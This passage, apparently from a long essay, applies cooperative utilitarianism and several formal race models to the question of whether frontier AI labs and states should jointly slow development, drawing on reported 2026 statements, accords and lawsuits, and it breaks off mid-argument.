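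Chappell's *Co-operative Utilitarianism*, a short restatement of Regan, describes this as the difference between following a theory and merely conforming to it. One reader objected that we shouldn't judge a theory by agents who just happen to do what it recommends, because other people respond to what they expect an agent to do. Chappell agreed, and took this to be Regan's point. He added that agents needn't always follow the theory, as long as each reliably knows that the other is using the procedure this once.

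Sobel notes that true beliefs about one another could lead even committed followers of the theory to the worse pattern. They might form these beliefs by guessing correctly, or by telling each other what they intend and being believed. For example, three labs might race because each correctly predicts that the others will, even if all three would gladly join a pause. But because the theory is adaptable, they can't all have satisfied it, so at least one must have been wrong about who was available to cooperate. The natural mistake is to infer from a rival's racing that it wouldn't join a pause. Labs that know the theory can guard against this by asking their rivals what they would do if others joined them, as well as what they expect to do.

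### Portmore's rival diagnosis

Portmore agrees with Regan that a moral theory has to require more than acts, but he thinks the missing requirement is to have the right attitudes. In his version of Regan's example, two people called Coop and Uncoop have the buttons. Members of their species have a letter C on their foreheads whenever they want everyone to cooperate. Coop wants to cooperate and will push if and only if he sees a C on Uncoop's forehead. Uncoop doesn't want to cooperate, so he has no C, and neither of them pushes.

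Under act consequentialism, Uncoop is right not to push, because Coop isn't going to. Yet Uncoop could have secured 10 by wanting to cooperate and pushing. If he pushed only because his commanding officer ordered him to, he would still lack C, Coop wouldn't push, and the result would be 0. People don't usually acquire desires by choosing to, so a theory that covers only voluntary acts can't require Uncoop to want to cooperate.

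Portmore's alternative, attitude-consequentialism, holds that people ought to have every attitude they have decisive reason to have, and none they lack sufficient reason to have. It also holds that they ought to do whatever they would do if they met that standard. Uncoop has decisive reason to want cooperation, because it would do the most good. If he wanted it, Coop would push, so the outcome would be 10 if Uncoop pushed and 0 if he didn't. Uncoop therefore ought to intend to push, and to push.

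The theory also avoids Regan's difficulties with beliefs and telepaths, because Portmore requires intentions only of people who can form them and doesn't require anyone to choose a particular procedure. In the published version of his argument, *Consequentialism and Coordination* (2018), what a person ought to do in future depends on what she would do if she now formed all the attitudes and did all the acts required of her.

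Portmore thinks we shouldn't rely on other people's cooperation whether or not it will come. But he also thinks we should treat their acts as something we can merely predict, like the path of a hurricane, only if we have no more control over them than over a hurricane. We may have control over what others do through our attitudes as well as our acts. So if a lab's rivals would stop if they saw that it sincerely wanted a joint pause, the lab can't excuse itself by saying that they are racing now.

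But Uncoop's change of attitude helps only because the others can see it on his forehead. Suppose A, B and C all sincerely want a joint pause, none can see that the others do, and all three are racing. If A alone held back, the value would fall from 4 to 2, so Portmore's theory permits A to intend to race, and the same goes for B and C. All three can satisfy attitude-consequentialism and still end up with a value of 4. Portmore's theory therefore isn't adaptable, and where labs can't see one another's attitudes, it leaves them with the problem that Regan set out to solve. Under Regan's theory, each lab must not only want the pause but also be right about which of the others would join.

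## Which labs count as willing to cooperate

A lab can't easily tell which others would cooperate with it, because they are trying to work out the same thing about it. Suppose lab A is deciding whether lab B is a partner. A has to find out whether B wants the best joint result, understands the situation and has correctly identified its own partners. But A may be one of those partners, so A can't tell whether B has identified them correctly until A knows whether it qualifies itself, which depends partly on whether A has judged B correctly.

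Regan had to deal with this regress because his guarantee depends on doing so. Suppose Whiff and Poof both want to cooperate, but each believes the other is unwilling. Neither pushes, so they get 6 instead of 10. A theory that counted both of them as acting rightly wouldn't be adaptable. A and B would be in the same position if each raced because it believed the other was unwilling to cooperate. Relying on an unwilling lab also does harm. If A relies on B, but B and C both race, A holds back alone and common value falls to 2.

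Regan argues that, to escape the regress, A needs to know only that B will act on its own conclusion about the best pattern, whatever that conclusion is. A doesn't need to predict what B will finally do. If A could predict that, it could work out its best response, and Regan's theory would add nothing.

### Starting with everyone

The five steps of Regan's sketch don't solve the problem. Suppose Whiff follows them perfectly, while Poof is willing but miscalculates and decides that the best pattern is for Whiff to push alone. Whiff pushes, Poof doesn't, and they get 0.

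Regan tries adding a step at which each agent checks the other's reasoning. Poof can then make a mistake at this step by wrongly deciding that Whiff has blundered, so he stops relying on Whiff and doesn't push. Whiff has found no mistake in Poof's earlier reasoning, so he pushes, and they get 0 again. A second check on the first would give Poof another place to go wrong, as would every further check. A single check that also covered itself would be circular, because whether Whiff had passed it would depend on whether Poof had, and vice versa.

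Regan's solution, which he calls procedure P, begins by treating everyone as a possible partner and then removes those who fail. In a condensed form, with labs as the agents, it tells each lab to do the following:

1. Put every other lab on a list of possible partners.
2. Remove any lab that won't act on its own conclusions.
3. Work out what the labs off the list will do, and then the best joint pattern for yourself and the labs still on it.
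4. Check whether any lab on the list has made a mistake so far. If one has, remove it and return to step 3.
5. Check whether any lab on the list is itself returning to step 3. If one is, remove those that aren't, and return as well.
6. If nobody is returning, do your part in the pattern.

Step 4 covers only the steps before it, so it doesn't have to include a check of itself. Step 5 covers mistakes made too late for step 4 to catch. If Poof wrongly decides at step 4 that Whiff has blundered, Poof goes back to step 3. Whiff notices this at step 5 and goes back too. On this second pass, Whiff finds Poof's mistake, removes him from the list and works out that Poof won't push. Whiff therefore doesn't push either, and they get 6 instead of 0.

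Agents who follow the procedure correctly never remove one another, because they remove only agents who have made a mistake. If two labs remove each other, at least one of them has made a mistake, so they can't both have satisfied the theory. Regan also proves that the procedure ends after a finite number of steps.

Once only the correct followers are left, the procedure still doesn't settle whether they should act or go round again. Either is fine as long as they all do the same thing. Regan denies that this is circular, since what Jones should do depends on what Smith *does*, not on what Smith should do. He thinks any plausible consequentialist theory will have some feature like this, and here, at least, the group gets its best result either way.

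The list of cooperators starts with every lab, but the procedure requires correct beliefs, so a lab that would promise to pause and then keep training comes off the list at step 2. To remove a rival, a lab needs a reason specific to that rival, not just the general difficulty of being sure who will cooperate.

### Partners who want different things

Regan's cooperators all want the best results for everyone. He concedes that this definition may be too narrow, because many people would say that two people who care only about themselves have cooperated if both resist the temptation to betray the other in a prisoner's dilemma. He thinks a slight extension might cover this case, since even these two have to recognise that they share a problem and have parallel interests in overcoming it.

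The extension matters for companies, which would probably slow down for mixed reasons. Suppose B would join a pause only because a catastrophe would ruin it too and because no rival would gain on it during the pause. B isn't a cooperator by Regan's strict definition. But its partners may lose nothing by treating it as one, because Regan's theory requires only that B do its part in the best pattern.

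The difference matters when the best pattern of behavior burdens one lab more than the other. It might require B to share valuable safety research with A, or to stay paused after A has resumed. A lab that joined for mutual advantage has no reason to accept a role that leaves it worse off, even if the world would gain far more than the lab would lose.

A pact can also benefit its members while harming other people. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) describes an antitrust suit by four people who pay for the companies' chatbots. The plaintiffs argue that an agreement to slow down would reduce what subscribers get for their money. An impartial cooperator would weigh that loss against the harm a slower pace might prevent, while a lab seeking only mutual advantage would ignore it unless customers left.

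A company needn't be perfectly impartial to be a reliable partner. Harrod asked only that people be "sufficiently moral", and we can use the three-lab example to work out how moral is sufficient. Suppose A values each outcome at its common value, plus a bonus if A races. If B is holding back and C is racing, A gets 7 by holding back and 2 plus the bonus by racing, so it holds back if the bonus is less than 5. If B and C are both holding back, A gets 10 by holding back and 7 plus the bonus by racing, so it holds back only if the bonus is less than 3. With a bonus of 4, A would hold back when only B does, but race when both B and C hold back. Labs planning a pause should therefore ask whether a partner would still want to be in it once everyone else had joined.

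### Loyalty to shareholders or country

A lab may think its bias is a duty. Its directors have obligations to shareholders, and its executives may believe they owe more to their own country than to others. Moralities that give different people different aims are called agent-relative. Parfit argued that such moralities can be directly collectively self-defeating, which means that everyone's aims are worse achieved if everyone successfully follows the morality than if no one does.

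In *Agent-Relative Consequentialism and Collective Self-Defeat*, Hammerton (2020) describes Parfit's example of two parents. Each can save either her own child from a lesser harm or the other's child from a greater one. Whatever the other parent does, each child is better off if its own parent protects it. But if both parents do this, both children suffer the greater harm, whereas they would have suffered only the lesser one if each parent had saved the other's child.

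Two labs in different countries could be in the same position. Suppose that by racing, each lab would save 1,000 people in its own country through faster medical progress and cause 2,000 deaths in the other country. Whatever the other lab does, racing leaves a lab's own country 1,000 lives better off, so each lab does its duty to its country by racing. But if both race, each country saves 1,000 people and loses 2,000, which is worse for both than if neither had raced.

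A lab that cares mainly about not causing harm itself can run into the same problem. Hammerton discusses a case by the philosophers Andrew Forcehimes and Luke Semrau, in which Charlie and Debbie will each kill three children. Each has a drug that would prevent one killing if its owner took it, or two if the other person took it. If each tries to minimise their own killings, each takes their own drug and kills two children. If they had swapped drugs, each would have killed one. Similarly, each of two labs might prevent one accident by keeping its safety team, or two by lending the team to its rival. If each concentrates on making its own models safe, both have more accidents than if they had swapped teams.

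Parfit's remedy is a rule like the one he gave the fishermen, on which each should make the sacrifice if enough others will. Hammerton shows how an agent-relative consequentialist can include this rule, by ranking outcomes in which the agent is one of enough cooperators above those in which he isn't. Hammerton also considers the objection that this repair is ad hoc. One of his replies is that moral theories wrongly neglect the combined effects of sets of acts, as Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons*. Parfit later gave up that view, which weakens this reply, but Hammerton's other replies don't depend on it. He points out that theories with complicated rules can reasonably add another to meet a serious objection, and that several critics think common-sense morality already avoids self-defeat.

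A patriotic lab that accepts Parfit's remedy would join a pause if enough others joined and the pause was better for its own country than a race. It would refuse to follow the best pattern for the world if that pattern left its country worse off than a race would, and the other labs would have to plan around that refusal.

### Labs that others can only influence

Regan's cooperators take into account how non-cooperators would react to them. A lab that is unwilling to cooperate can therefore still contribute to a slowdown, as long as it responds to pressure.

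Meta may be an example. In *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, Huamani (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected a coordinated slowdown in September. He said each lab should make sure its own technology is safe, and that labs face "significant liability" if their models cause harm. If he is right about the liability, courts and legislators could change Meta's pace without its agreement. The willing labs should then include Meta's likely reaction in their forecast, but they shouldn't give Meta a role that depends on its goodwill, because a lab that slows down because of a fine will probably speed up again if the fine goes away.

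A lab that refuses one plan may still join another. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he welcomed "deliberate pacing" but that a handful of companies shouldn't control it. He objected to who would make the plan, so he might join one drawn up by a wider group.

### Whether a company can be willing

Parfit's view that a group's decisions are just its members' decisions casts doubt on whether a lab can be willing to cooperate. But Regan says his theory can be understood as requiring only that an agent formulate the right propositions and act on them, without any special feeling of conviction. A lab could meet this requirement, since its board can adopt a plan and the company can carry it out.

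The harder requirement is that a cooperator be *able* to do its part, by which Regan means psychologically able to follow through without backsliding at the last minute. The corporate equivalent of backsliding would be a board or investors overruling a sincere chief executive when the pause begins to hurt the company. A chief executive's willingness therefore doesn't show that the company is willing.

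The labs showed many signs of internal division in 2026. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief AI scientist, signed the July statement in *Pacing the Frontier* two months before Zuckerberg rejected coordination. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. But Axios reported that the New York legislator Alex Bores had pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, publicly agreed with Coxon's warning about the danger but said the company was doing its best.

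Investors also put pressure on labs. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) notes that labs could in theory slow down at any time, but that Anthropic and OpenAI have both been heading for potentially record-breaking share offerings. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then said the company would not go public this year because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. This is some evidence of readiness to cooperate, because it frees OpenAI for a while from shareholders who might object to a pause.

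Regan addresses his theory to "time-slices" of agents, so Jones on Tuesday has to coordinate with Jones on Wednesday as he would with somebody else. This suits companies well, though it seems pedantic for a person. A lab that agrees to a pause in November may have new directors, new shareholders and a stronger rival by March. Its partners need to know whether the company that exists in March will keep the agreement.

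If a company isn't willing to cooperate, some of its employees may still be. They can argue for a delay, decline to work on a training run or resign, as Coxon did. The willing group could then consist of people from several labs, who would have to plan around their employers' behaviour. That group could do much less than the labs could, but more than any one of its members.

### What the labs said and did in 2026

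A lab shows readiness if it accepts a real disadvantage or makes a commitment others can check. It makes a conditional offer if it says what it would do and what others would have to do first. If it just endorses a goal, it has agreed only in words.

The July statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, mostly expressed agreement in words. Its signatories asked for the government's help but didn't commit to slowing anything down themselves. The AI Daily Brief found that the most common criticism was "You could just stop". The July text gives the number of signatures as 1,171, while The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* gave it as 1,134.

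That criticism is unfair to a signatory who believes that stopping alone would do no good, since they may still be willing to stop with others. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that no individual actor was willing to stop unilaterally, and that the answer was to coordinate. The criticism is fairer to the signatories as a group, because they included Amodei and senior scientists from rival labs, who could have begun to design a joint slowdown. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he would like labs to do that before the government got involved. He signed because the statement would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed. Such knowledge is valuable to Regan's cooperators, who have to know that others see the problem as they do. But the statement was evidence about individual employees, not about what any company would do.

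In his September essay, Amodei went further and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, whatever its rivals did. He put limits on the pace of development in a second step, which he said required coordination across the industry. He therefore showed that Anthropic was ready to accept inspection and made a conditional offer to slow down, but he didn't say by how much.

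*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the times of the replies to Amodei, who published at 10 a.m. on 12 September. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right" an hour later. Altman agreed at 12.30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier", and at 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed working through. Musk and Hassabis expressed agreement but made no commitments. Altman went further by saying OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). He named no delay, but he said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before acting on safety, which gave up two excuses it might have used later.

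That night David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, it would show that they were after "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favoured them, or were playing election-season politics. This is a fairer test of the two companies together than of either alone. In the three-lab example, a willing lab with no partner should race, so its racing wouldn't prove that it was insincere. But if each company was willing and knew that the other was, and if two labs were enough to make restraint worthwhile, they had no need to wait for a law. They might still have had an innocent reason not to slow down, if they thought two labs were too few or feared being sued for coordinating.

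The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, is little evidence that they are willing to slow down. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists internal controls, audits and board oversight among the accord's terms, all voluntary. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump backed rapid construction of data centres at the same time. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the deal as pressing ahead, sounding optimistic and self-policing. The companies agreed in words to inspection but not to restraint. Outside audits could still help willing labs later by making it easier to see whether a partner was keeping to a pause.

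Anthropic's six-week delay is the clearest case of readiness to cooperate, regardless of how much it achieves. Amodei described the company's November measures as "voluntary and unilateral", so it wasn't waiting for anyone else to act. Some readers doubted that the delay was real. In a comment on the post by StanislavKrym, one asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the time on later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that staff would expose such a public deception. Evaluators inside the company would be better able than outsiders to determine whether the delay was real.

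Even a real delay doesn't show that Anthropic would do its part in a larger plan. A lab might delay for six weeks because its security needed the work, yet refuse to join a six-month pause with other labs. Anthropic's other November measure is more informative. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese-language report, points out that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days of everyone. Anthropic will wait the 14 days alone, and it offers to wait the rest if its rivals must do so too. Within hours, OpenAI responded by proposing two safety principles for the whole industry, but these didn't match the 14-day wait.

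### "I will if you will"

Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, summarised Anthropic's position as "please slow all the frontier labs down, including us", with no promise to stop alone. He thought this was rational. Suppose things have an 80 per cent chance of going well if Anthropic moves quickly, but only 60 per cent if another lab does so in its place. Anthropic would then make matters worse by dropping out. But another lab could reason the same way with the names reversed, and each could sincerely tell the other that it would slow down if the other did.

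The outcome depends on what "if you will" means. If A means that it will slow down once B has slowed down, and B means the same, neither ever slows down. Both keep their word, and common value stays at 4. If each means that it will slow down if the other is *ready* to, they may do better, but the regress returns. If A is ready only if B is, and B is ready only if A is, their statements are consistent with both being ready and with neither being ready.

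Regan avoids this by making only the conduct conditional. His first step, being ready to cooperate, applies even to an agent with no partner. A lone lab gives up very little by being ready, since it can go on racing until a partner appears. A lab that refuses to be ready until its rivals are ready therefore makes itself useless as a partner without avoiding any risk.

A lab could state its willingness to cooperate as a commitment that others can match. For example, A might publish a commitment to delay its next training run by three months, starting on the day that at least one of the other two labs publishes the same commitment. If B does so, both delays start together, so neither lab has to go first, and A never holds back alone. How many labs the commitment should require depends on how much their joint restraint is worth. Two are enough in the original example, where the joint restraint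 of two labs is worth 7, but all three would be needed if it were worth only 3. The labs would also need some way to check that the delays were real.

By this standard, the offers of 2026 were incomplete. Altman, Musk and Hassabis didn't say how much they would slow down or who else would have to join. Amodei gave more detail, including an upper limit set by the American lead over China, but he looked to governments to bring the others in.

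The labs do have one legitimate reason for being vague. The plaintiffs in the antitrust suit treat the public replies of 12 September as an illegal agreement, and a precise exchange of terms would presumably strengthen their case. Amodei had foreseen this problem and asked the government to mediate such discussions or at least enable them. The plaintiffs don't object to a company deciding on its own to slow down, so a lab can still show that it is willing to cooperate by acting, as Anthropic did. But if the government allowed labs to discuss terms and a lab still wouldn't name any, its rivals would have good reason to stop counting it as willing to cooperate.

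## What models of the race say about joint restraint

A lab needs partners only if holding back alone wouldn't help. That depends on how common value changes as each additional lab holds back. For some sets of numbers, the three views imply the same choice for every lab.

### When the views agree

Here is the three-lab example again, with three other sets of numbers:

| Labs holding back | Original | Every step helps | Every step hurts | One helps, two hurt |
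|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| One | 2 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Two | 7 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| All three | 10 | 10 | 2 | 10 |

If every step toward joint restraint helps, holding back is A's best response to anything B and C do. Act consequentialism, COP and cooperative utilitarianism then all require A to hold back, even if B and C will race anyway.

If every step toward restraint does more harm than good, then by the same reasoning every lab should race. This could be the case if new models did a great deal of good and going slowly did little for safety.

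The last column shows that the views can disagree even when one lab's restraint helps on its own. The common value rises to 5 when one lab holds back but falls to 3 when two do, perhaps because the lab still racing then gains a dangerous lead. If only A holds back, no lab can improve the outcome by changing course, so all three satisfy act consequentialism even though the value is 5 and could have been 10. If C is sure to race, COP still requires both A and B to hold back, which gives a value of 3, whereas cooperative utilitarians would arrange for only one of them to hold back.

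When each lab has one act that is best whatever the others do, all three views agree, because the best joint pattern is then for every lab to do its own best act.

### Two firms choosing how fast to go

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), an early formal model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, each developer chooses once how much safety to give up for speed. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the payoffs. A developer gets 1 for winning safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" if a rival wins safely. With enmity at 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster, so each developer has a strong reason to cut corners, which pushes the others to cut corners too. With enmity at 0, all developers get the same payoff from any given outcome, so none of them cares who wins as long as the winner is safe.

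In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two firms that can adjust their speed at every moment. Safety research raises a capability threshold at a steady rate. While the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's, but both profits rise if the two advance together.

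Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, in which neither firm could gain by changing its strategy alone. In one equilibrium, both firms always race. In another, which they call pacing, what tied firms do depends on how far they are from the threshold:

- Below the threshold, both race, because doing so is safe.
- At the threshold, both advance only as fast as safety does.
- A little above it, both pause until safety catches up.
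- Far above it, both race. A pause would take so long that the firms would lose too much growth, and their existing models would stay dangerous throughout.

If one firm is behind, it races to catch up while the leader decides when to wait.

The equilibria that exist depend on the risk. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own development raises its profit, β the rate at which its rival's development lowers it, and g the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing as the effective hazard, the constant disaster rate that would make racing from the threshold worth the same to a firm as it is under the actual risks.

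| Effective hazard | Result |
|---|---|
| **Below (1 − g)(α − β)** | Racing is an equilibrium, and tied firms can't pace for ever |
| **Between the two cutoffs** | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| **Above (1 − g)α** | Pacing is an equilibrium, and always racing isn't |

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety instead advances at 90 per cent of top speed, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so firms have reason to pace at much lower levels of risk.

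Between the cutoffs, the firms face the same difficulty as the three labs, except that the payoffs are private. In one example with a hazard of 0.9, a firm with a small lead could slow down until its rival caught up. If the rival kept racing throughout, the leader would earn 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. That loss of only about 1.5 per cent is enough to make a selfish firm race, even though both firms would earn more by pacing together.

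Secrecy makes pacing harder. If firms see each other's progress only when models are deployed, a firm can build up a lead before its rival responds. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing is therefore sustainable only if the delay before rivals see each other's progress is short enough. Outside evaluators with continuous access, like those Amodei committed Anthropic to in September, could shorten that delay. In the older model, by contrast, developers take more risks when they know more about their rivals' progress, but they choose only once, so they can't use what they learn to respond to a rival that speeds up.

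### Three labs and a common rule

Gan models three labs. Each chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capability research, puts 5 per cent into safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. The race begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab would destroy every lab's stake. Finishing early improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by about 2.5.

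In Gan's main scenario, racing labs put half their computing power into capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent from an AI Futures Project scenario and uses them as illustrations, not estimates. If the labs followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would put 0.06 per cent of their computing power into capability research and finish in 69 months, with a 6 per cent chance of catastrophe.

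The difference is so large because a racing lab accepts another month's delay only if that reduces the cumulative hazard, the disaster rate added up over the whole period, by at least 0.083. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.0025 is enough. The prize accounts for 0.075 of the racing lab's threshold, and another 0.005 arises because each lab counts only a third of the risk it adds.

Gan then asks what one lab could achieve by slowing down while its rivals responded in their own interests:

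| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe, one lab restrained | Chance of catastrophe, all three bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

A lab that limits itself alone achieves 27 to 30 per cent of the reduction that the same limit would achieve if it bound every lab. Its rivals also slow down a little in these cases, but if the prize were small compared with the rest of what the labs have at stake, the rivals could respond to slight restraint by speeding up.

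Gan doesn't expect voluntary accords to slow the race. The White House accord leaves each lab free to choose its speed, so each still gains as much by going faster. But its audits could reduce the danger by getting labs to do more safety research. If every lab raised its safety share from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent, even though the labs would respond by raising their capability share to 75 per cent. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the chance of catastrophe would be 4 per cent.

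In Gan's model, where labs maximise their own payoffs, a voluntary pledge on speed would also fail because each lab could gain by breaking it. Regan's cooperators would keep such a pledge if doing so were their part in the best joint pattern of behaviour, so the model can't show that every voluntary agreement would fail.

### When the rivals are states

Katzke and Futerman argue that states would race to build superintelligence on the assumption that it would give one of them a decisive military advantage, and that this same assumption makes the race dangerous. If it is correct, a rival might attack before the system was finished. A system that powerful would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it, and whoever controlled it could overpower their own country's institutions.

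Katzke and Futerman describe the race as a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With these numbers, a state does best to hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will. This helps explain why they think checks on an agreement could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

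Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum turn the prisoner's dilemma into a similar table in three steps. They first lower the payoff of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of the risks of AI takeover, misuse and war. Racing is still dominant, since 1 is better than the 0 a state gets by holding back alone. They then lower the payoff of racing alone from 4 to 3, because rivals could steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres. Finally, they raise the payoff of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperation would reduce the risks and have benefits of its own. This last change makes each state strictly prefer to hold back if the other does.

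Their conclusion therefore depends heavily on how good cooperation would be. They take no stand on whether a state should race against a rival that is certain to race. They acknowledge that the dangers of a race might be much worse than a rival's victory. If so, a mutual race should score below 0, and racing would no longer be the best response even to a rival that races.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a formula for when a side does better by pausing if its rival also pauses. Suppose a side gains W if it safely builds superintelligence, each side loses D if the builder loses control of it, and both get 0 if nobody builds it. If the chance of losing control is q, building while the rival pauses has an expected payoff of (1 − q)W − qD, so pausing is better once q exceeds W/(W + D). If losing control is 9 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 per cent, and if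 it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 per cent.

When the rival is building superintelligence anyway, though, pausing never helps in this model unless disaster is certain, because only the winner's system can cause the disaster and both sides are equally likely to lose control. The author notes in a comment that if the loser's system could also cause a disaster, pausing might be best whatever the rival did.

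Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow lone restraint to pay. Two states each race or pause. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, and if a pausing state wins, there is none. A safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe costs each state C. For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, their formulas give these results:

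| Cost of catastrophe, C | Result |
|---|---|
| **Below about 1.6** | Both race |
| **About 1.6 to 8.9** | Both pause or both race, as in a trust dilemma |
| **Above about 8.9** | Each pauses whatever the other does |

If losing safely is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the cutoffs fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. When the states aren't evenly matched, there can also be a range in which the leader pauses but the laggard races to overtake it.

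In this model, a state that "pauses" can still build superintelligence, and when both pause, one of them still wins. In the evenly matched case, a state that pauses alone wins about 18 per cent of the time, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15 to about 12 per cent. A state that stopped completely would have no chance of winning, so the model may make a true moratorium look easier to sustain than it would be.

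In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by contrast, players race however large the catastrophe would be. Both sides would suffer it, so it cancels out of each player's decision about whether to move first. This makes sense if the rival will go ahead anyway and the danger will be just as great, but not if waiting could lead to a joint pause or safer development.

### From private payoffs to common value

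These models are mostly about self-interest. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, Roussel's group at KU Leuven's Chair Ethics and AI stresses that its argument is "not a moral appeal".

An example from Katzke and Futerman shows how far national interest can diverge from common value. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't build, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will, which the United States considers as bad for itself as losing control, whether or not China keeps control. It is then in the United States' interest to build. But if China would also have a 10 per cent chance of losing control, the risk of a worldwide catastrophe is 10 per cent if the United States builds and 2 per cent if it doesn't.

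To score the models by common value, we have to add the harms and benefits to people outside the labs. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to pace if they counted society's losses. Harms to outsiders matter less in *To regulate or not* (2019), where a careless developer bears the whole loss from its own setback and so has a selfish reason to take care.

An impartial lab should ignore gains that come only at another lab's expense. The prize in Gan's model is such a gain, because some lab wins it however fast they all go. If the prize didn't depend on speed, even labs that counted only their own share of the risk would cut their research share from 50 to 0.33 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 12 per cent.

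What one lab's restraint does to the risk then depends on where the danger comes from:

| Model | Source of the danger | Effect of one developer's restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Gan | Every lab adds to it | Risk falls |
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | The more advanced firm | No change if the firms are tied |
| *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* | The winner | No change |
| Roussel and colleagues | The winner, if it raced | Risk falls a little |

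Gan treats the industry's hazard as the average of the three labs' hazards. If all three labs kept their research share at 50 per cent, the chance of avoiding catastrophe would be 25 per cent. It would be about 39 per cent with one lab restrained to 0.06 per cent, 61 per cent with two and 94 per cent with all three, with any other labs still at 50 per cent. Because each lab's restraint raises the chance, each should hold back under all three moral views unless delay has large disadvantages for the rest of the world.

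The case for joint restraint depends on labs using the extra time well. In Gan's main scenario, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two-thirds. If labs learned nothing about safety in that time, delay would only prolong their exposure to dangerous models. Even a common rule wouldn't slow them down then, and racing would be best on all three views.

If the danger comes only from the leader or the winner, a lab that stops alone may achieve nothing. This is Parfit's flat valley. If the lab's own models would have done any good, stopping alone makes the outcome worse, which turns the flat valley into a lower peak. Two labs could then be stuck racing even though it would be far better if both stopped, so the views disagree as they do in the original three-lab example.

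None of these recent models captures Anthropic's worry that a lone pause would put less careful developers in the lead, because none lets one racer be more careful than another. Suppose instead that A and B are equally likely to win if both race, but A's victory would carry a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe and B's a 15 per cent chance:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0% | 15% |
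| **A races** | 5% | 10% |

If both labs race, the risk is 10 per cent. It rises to 15 per cent if only A stops and falls to 5 per cent if only B stops. Only the more careful lab can defend racing on the ground that stopping alone would increase the risk, so at least one lab is wrong if both use this defence, and the more careful lab should still stop if the other will.

Models of self-interest can still help a willing lab, because it has to predict what holdouts will do. Rivals whose own risks are in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range might hold back once they trusted the lab to do the same. If rivals see little risk to their own profits, reassurance won't be enough, and the lab should plan for them to keep racing unless something else, such as legal liability, changes their incentives.

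## How much restraint is best when some developers refuse

In the three-lab example, each lab either races or holds back. Real labs can slow down by a week or by two years, so labs that are willing to slow down when another refuses also have to decide by how much. Under cooperative utilitarianism, the right amount depends on how the holdout will respond.

### A group twelve months ahead

Suppose that at full speed, developers A and B will reach a dangerous level of capability in one year, and C, which won't cooperate, will reach it in two. If A and B get there first, the chance of catastrophe is 30 per cent with no slowdown, 26 per cent if both slow by three months, 20 per cent if they slow by nine and 12 per cent if they slow by eighteen, because slowing gives them more time for safety work. If C gets there first, the chance is 40 per cent, because C takes less care. These numbers are invented,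 and they leave out any benefits that a slowdown would postpone.

The chance of catastrophe then depends on how C reacts to a slowdown:

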